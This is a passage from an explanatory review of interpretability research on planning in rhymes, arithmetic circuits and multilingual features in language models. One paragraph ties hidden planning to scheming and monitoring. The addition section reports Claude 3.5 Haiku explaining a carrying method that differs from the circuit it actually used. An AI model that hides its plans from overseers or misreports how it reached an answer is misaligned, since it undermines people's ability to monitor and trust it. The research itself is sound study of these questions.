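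The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. But steering with averages from many more prompts raised the success rate at the newline to 85–95%, so the basic result seems reliable.

Ma and Rui also show that finding rhyme information in a model isn't enough to establish that the model uses it to choose the rhyme. Their probes found this information at the newline in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but replacing the activity there had almost no effect on the rhyme. The newline may contain the information only because it attends to the word before it.

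### A failed replication in small models

In April, Jacopin (2026) reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that he had replicated Anthropic's planning site in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Injecting "around" into one poem raised the word's probability from almost zero to 46%, but only at one token position. That position was the end of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, while Anthropic's planning site was a whole line earlier. In July, he added a note saying that he had replicated the dependence on a single position but not the planning site itself.

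His September study had the models write a whole line. When he injected "around" at the newline in Gemma, it became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. The rhyme did not change, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." The injection had a strong effect, but only on the next word.

The choice of features could explain this result. Jacopin looked for features that promote particular words, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced backwards from a finished rhyme, so he might have missed the ones that hold a plan. Feature quality also varies a lot, and effect sizes differed by more than six orders of magnitude between his combinations of model and transcoder. So he also tried activation patching, which needs no features. He replaced all of Gemma's activity at the newline with activity from a poem identical except for the word to rhyme with. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the other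 poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the change.

That makes a hidden plan at the newline unlikely in Gemma 2 2B, though he couldn't run the same test on the other models because they rhymed too poorly. Nainani, Watts and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion on the original carrot prompt in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). They found that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and that the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

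Size probably explains some of the difference from Haiku, but it can't be the only factor, because Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use the newline and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B apparently does. Ma and Rui didn't test any Gemma 2 models, however.

### How far ahead do they plan?

Even in Gemma 3 27B, the newline might represent only the rhyme sound, not a particular word. The model could start a line that has to rhyme with "fright" and choose between "night", "light" and many other words only at the end. Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui mainly measured whether the line ended in the right rhyme family. The Claude experiments are stronger evidence that the model plans a specific word, because researchers intervened on a particular word and the line then ended with it.

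Studies also differ in how they measure backward planning. Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, such as "trick" in "And stood for years, enduring every trick", then asked the model to complete the second line again. If the earlier words lead up to the rhyme, the model should often produce the same rhyme even without the first line to show that it is writing a couplet. All the models did this more often than chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

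Hanna and Ameisen compared two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written while they steered the model towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word from each version, then steered the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the missing word. The new rhyme was about equally likely after either version, so the wording written under steering did not noticeably help lead to it.

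These results are easier to reconcile if models plan only the last few words. In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, steering changed only the end of the line, from "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain". In Gemma 2 9B, they found that two attention heads carried most of the steering effect, usually towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 14B sometimes activates a feature for "night" just before writing "in the night". They found such features in a small minority of couplets, but a phrase like that could be enough to make a rhyme more likely in the first test.

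The clearest backward planning in Qwen3 extends only one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the next word is "accountant". The 14B model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases a model had got wrong.

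The planned word "accountant" seems to promote "an" through separate features that determine the article, rather than directly, as it might if the model treated "an accountant" as one long word. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the "accountant" features again while holding all the others fixed, most of the benefit disappeared. The models also planned for the number in "there is 1 dog left", where the one-long-word explanation is much less plausible.

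### Is this really planning?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object to the word "planning". Haiku's "rabbit" features are ordinary features for rabbits, and a line about grabbing a carrot makes rabbits an obvious topic. Once those features are active, it isn't surprising that Haiku writes about hunger and ends with "rabbit". This could be another case of breadcrumbs. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that, in Gemma 2, features that help with the next token contributed more to predictions of later tokens than features computed in advance for later use. None of the rhyme experiments shows a model comparing possible lines or working through the steps towards a goal, which is what people usually mean by planning.

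The best objection to the topic explanation is that it doesn't account for where the word appears. Jacopin's small models wrote the injected word immediately, whereas Haiku usually put it at the end of the line and wrote words that led up to it. The breadcrumbs explanation doesn't rule out backward planning. If Haiku represents "rabbit" at the newline because that helps it choose the next word, then a later word is influencing an earlier one, which is what backward planning means.

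"Planning" seems a fair word for what Claude 3.5 Haiku does if it means only that the model represents a later word and uses it to shape the line. The evidence for this in open models is much weaker. Nobody has shown anything like deliberation.

Hanna and Ameisen connect their work to scheming, in which a model secretly works towards goals of its own. Plans that never appear in a model's written reasoning would make scheming harder to detect. They saw little complex planning in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but think planning ability needs monitoring because it improves with model size.

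They also suspect that some kinds of training encourage planning ahead more than others. When a model learns to predict existing text, the text supplies the right "an" even if the model would have written "a", so failing to look ahead hurts its predictions only a little. But in reinforcement learning on its own outputs, the model has to continue from whatever it wrote.

Planning a rhyme is very different from planning a deception and much easier to study, because researchers know which word to look for and can trace back from it. A hidden goal may never produce a single revealing word, so Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from the internal direction for a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. Few researchers have tried this.

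## How does the model add numbers, and does it think in English?

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add 36 and 59 differently from the way most people learn at school. Students add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, then carry the 1 and add it to 3 and 5. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model estimates the size of the sum and works out the last digit in parallel, then combines the two to get 95.

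### Two pathways to 95

The attribution graph for "calc: 36+59=" has a rough pathway and an exact one. In the rough pathway, features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding roughly 36 to roughly 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The exact pathway deals only with last digits. Features for numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for adding a final 6 to a final 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The researchers call the features that combine the two numbers "lookup table" features, because Haiku seems to have memorised that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, as many people do.

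The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The next closest is 85, which is what a person would get by forgetting to carry the 1. The model therefore doesn't need a separate carrying step, as long as its estimate is less than five away from the true sum.

To label the features, the researchers measured how active each one was at the equals sign on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's results on a square, with one number along each side. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because pairs with the same total, such as 40 + 52 and 50 + 42, lie on a diagonal. The 6-and-9 feature forms a grid of evenly spaced dots, at 6 + 9, 16 + 9, 16 + 19 and so on.

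A feature that simply detects "the sum is 5" might seem more natural than a lookup table, but no feature can do this in one step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active when the total passes a threshold. If $u(a)$ is the input from the first number and $v(b)$ the input from the second, then

$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)]$$

If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both pass the threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must pass it too, although neither equals 5. So the model needs features for narrower combinations first.

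Anthropic's researchers tested the pathways by suppressing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, Haiku's answer became 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest. The tens digit stayed the same both times, which supports the idea that a separate pathway supplies it, but the last digits don't fit the explanation perfectly.

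### The same feature in a journal citation

The 6-and-9 feature is also active in text that isn't obviously about addition. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where a measurement had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was probably 45. In a list of references, it was active just before the year in "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995". The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 should date from 1959 + 36, or 1995.

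Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, and Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the same feature for citations as for plain sums, since the last digit changed from that of 6 + 9 to that of 9 + 9. They don't know how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition.

Haiku can also use a sum without outputting it. For example, it completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" by default, but in the graph they also feed features that use 9 as an intermediate step when the context shows that a multiplication follows.

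### The model's own explanation

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method and said it had "carried the 1". They also traced how it produced 95 in that conversation and found the same lookup and sum features as before.

The explanation is partly right, because Haiku does use the fact that 6 and 9 give a 5. But the explanation includes a carrying step, and the circuit Lindsey and colleagues found has an estimate instead. The transcoder could have missed some carrying, though the suppression experiments fit two parallel pathways fairly well. The researchers think Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a different process. If so, there is no particular reason for its explanation to match its method. One question about one sum can't show how often a model's explanations are wrong, but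 it does show that a model can get the right answer by one method and give a sensible explanation that describes another.

### Waves, rules or a helix?

Researchers studying open models have described addition in three other ways. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu et al., 2024) found that models represent numbers with repeating waves. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) argued that models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reported that models place numbers on a helix and add them by rotation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) later linked the waves to individual neurons.

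| Study | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Mainly GPT-2-XL, after extra training on addition | Adding numbers up to 260 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J | Adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Mainly adding numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Adding numbers from 1 to 100, and counting forward in months, weekdays and hours |

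The waves, known as Fourier features, work rather like Haiku's two pathways. A wave that repeats every 2 numbers separates odd from even, and one that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit. A very slow wave gives only a rough size. For "Put together 15 and 93", Zhou and colleagues could pick out 108 by adding just five waves. They also found that a copy of the network trained from scratch on addition used only the slow waves and was less accurate, so the model seems to get the fast ones from its original training on text.

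The helix uses the same sort of waves and adds a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the model's activity for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{T}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

with periods $T_i$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100, where the matrix $C$ places the result in the residual stream. Each period is like a clock face. On a clock with ten hours, 36 points to 6, and moving on by 59 takes the hand to 5. On a clock with a hundred hours, the hand ends at 95.

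In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 copy both numbers to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Patching in the fitted helix for one of the numbers raised the correct answer's score about 86% as much as patching in the model's full activity did. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the rotation that would produce the helix for the sum. That helix also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B, which was by far the most accurate of their three models.

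Nikankin and colleagues started from single neurons. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and promotes the numbers in that range. Given "226 − 68 =", it slightly raises the score of 158, along with those of many wrong answers. Other neurons follow other rules, and their combined effect makes 158 score highest. About 91% of the most important neurons fitted a recognisable rule. Removing the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The problems the model got wrong had more matching rules on average than those it got right, but together those rules raised the right answer's score slightly less.

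In all of these accounts, the model combines partial information about the sum, some about its size and some about remainders, such as whether the sum is odd. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remainders mostly to attention layers, while the other studies attribute them mostly to MLPs. The accounts also differ on whether to call the process an algorithm, but that seems partly a matter of taste. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier research into "algorithmic" and "heuristic" camps and puts the helix in the first and Zhou's waves in the second, although both are built from similar periodic features.

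The best evidence that neurons and waves describe one mechanism at different levels comes from Feucht and colleagues. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, that do much of the adding. Removing them cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, each of which is active at regular intervals and writes to the wave with that period. For example, two neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gives more weight to neighbouring numbers. A neuron can therefore look like a simple rule when studied alone, even though its group computes one wave of the sum.

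Llama uses the same neurons for ordinary addition and for working out which month comes six months after August. It first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". On some questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it found the right total (30) but failed to convert it to a month. Haiku similarly reuses ordinary addition for dates in the journal citation.

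Feucht and colleagues didn't test the rival accounts against each other, and they studied only one model. The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which covers a different task. It compares several explanations of how models judge which of two quantities is larger and favours heuristics, but notes that a model could use heuristics and exact computation together. Waves probably don't fully explain addition in Haiku either. Some of its important addition features respond to sums that start with particular digits, and repeating waves don't describe those well.

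### Following a longer calculation

The Jacobian lens lets researchers watch intermediate results appear in newer Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The lens showed none of the relevant numbers in roughly the first third of the layers. About 71% of the way through, they began to separate in the order the calculation requires. First 21 reached the top of the lens's list, then 42 about 8% further on, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these were the depths that mattered for the answer.

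The trace shows that Opus reaches 21 as an intermediate result, but not how it adds 4 and 17. Numbers are hard to change through the lens, as the earlier swaps showed with their poor results for number words. Across all four categories in that experiment (countries, months, animals and number words), the matching new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength.

Swapping worked better with larger numbers in a different test. Asked how many characters a line of text contained, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 46. When the researchers swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties, it answered 65. The swap also changed its answer from F to S when it was asked for the first letter of the count. But when the model continued the text and broke its lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the lens and the swap had no effect. The model must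 have been tracking the length in some other form, as it may do with small numbers in arithmetic.

### "Small" in three languages

Haiku reuses features across languages as well as across tasks. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found much the same circuit each time. The circuit has three parts that they could change separately: the operation (finding an opposite), the operand (small) and the language of the answer.

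To change the operation, the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and injected features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. They had to inject the features at six times their normal strength, but the swap began to work at about four times in all three languages. To change the operand, they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, also from an English prompt, and Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Replacing the early features that detect a prompt's language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

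But the circuits aren't identical. Of the 27 features the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning. A feature can be active without contributing much to the answer, so Haiku seems to use a largely shared set of concepts in somewhat different ways.

To see how common this sharing is, they compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. If $A$ is the set of features active anywhere in a paragraph and $B$ the set active in its translation, the overlap is

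$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If 300 features are active in English, 200 in French and 100 of those in both, the overlap is the 100 shared features divided by the 400 active in either language, or 25%. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. The first and last layers were highly language-specific, while the middle layers shared many more features. Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, which don't share a writing system.

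### Does English come first?

Haiku could be thinking in English even though it shares features across languages. If a model translated every question into English, the same "small" features would be active for prompts in any language, and features found on English prompts would also work on prompts in other languages.

Earlier studies had found signs of this. Chris Wendler and colleagues reported in 2024 that, when a model works in another language, its middle layers predict the English word before the word in the target language. They used the logit lens, an older method related to the Jacobian lens, which applies the model's last scoring step directly to earlier layers. Lisa Schut and colleagues found in 2025 that models favour English-like representations whatever language they are given. Lindsey and colleagues take Wendler's results to mean that concepts are shared across languages but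 are closest to English, while others treat them as evidence that models translate into English, reason in English and translate back.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku's middle layers are multilingual, with English as the default for output. In the antonym circuit, the shared features for saying "large" often have stronger direct links to the English words than to the French or Chinese ones, which depend more on features for saying a word in a particular language. An English quotation mark also works indirectly, by suppressing features that would otherwise make the model less likely to say "large" in English and more likely to say it in other languages.

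Later evidence from the Jacobian lens favours English. When a newer Claude model answered the Chinese version of the question, the lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer, 大. When the researchers swapped the English words for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"). The lens also showed the word "Chinese", so the researchers suggest that the model "thinks in English" in some sense and separately represents which language to translate into.

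The swap shows that the answer depends on activity that the lens labels "big", but not that this activity is specifically English. The lens can only label a concept with words from the model's vocabulary, so even a concept shared by all languages would appear under the word it most resembles. The role of the word "Chinese" is also uncertain. In another experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". It then identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

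Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, could test the role of English more directly, because they trained their own models. These were small, with about 178 million parameters, and learned from English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text in which the share of English ranged from 20% to 90%. One had no English at all. For each feature, they calculated how evenly its activity was spread across the five languages:

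$$H = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

Here $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active passages that are in language $l$. The rescaled score is 0 for a feature active in only one language and 1 for a feature equally active in all five.

Scores were highest in the middle layers for every mixture, including the one without English, and the researchers found the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B. A shared space can therefore develop without English, though it may require a deeper model, since the pattern was missing from their four-layer ones. As the share of English rose, the overlap between features specific to other languages and English features rose from 77% to 84%. A transcoder trained mostly on one language can be biased towards it, so the researchers trained theirs on equal amounts of all five.

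Several models probably think in English in the sense that their internal concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. The evidence that a model has to translate a question into English before it can answer is much weaker, and the features that Haiku shares across languages count somewhat against it.

Researchers could test the stronger claim by suppressing middle-layer features that respond only to English and checking whether Chinese answers get worse than when they suppress French-only features. They could also use distinctions that English words don't make. Chinese has separate everyday words for an older brother (哥哥) and a younger one (弟弟), and likewise for sisters. Suppose a model has to give the female equivalent of 哥哥. If its middle layers contained only the English concept "brother", it would have no basis for choosing between the words for "sister". If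 those layers keep the age difference and the answer depends on it, the model isn't simply thinking in English words.
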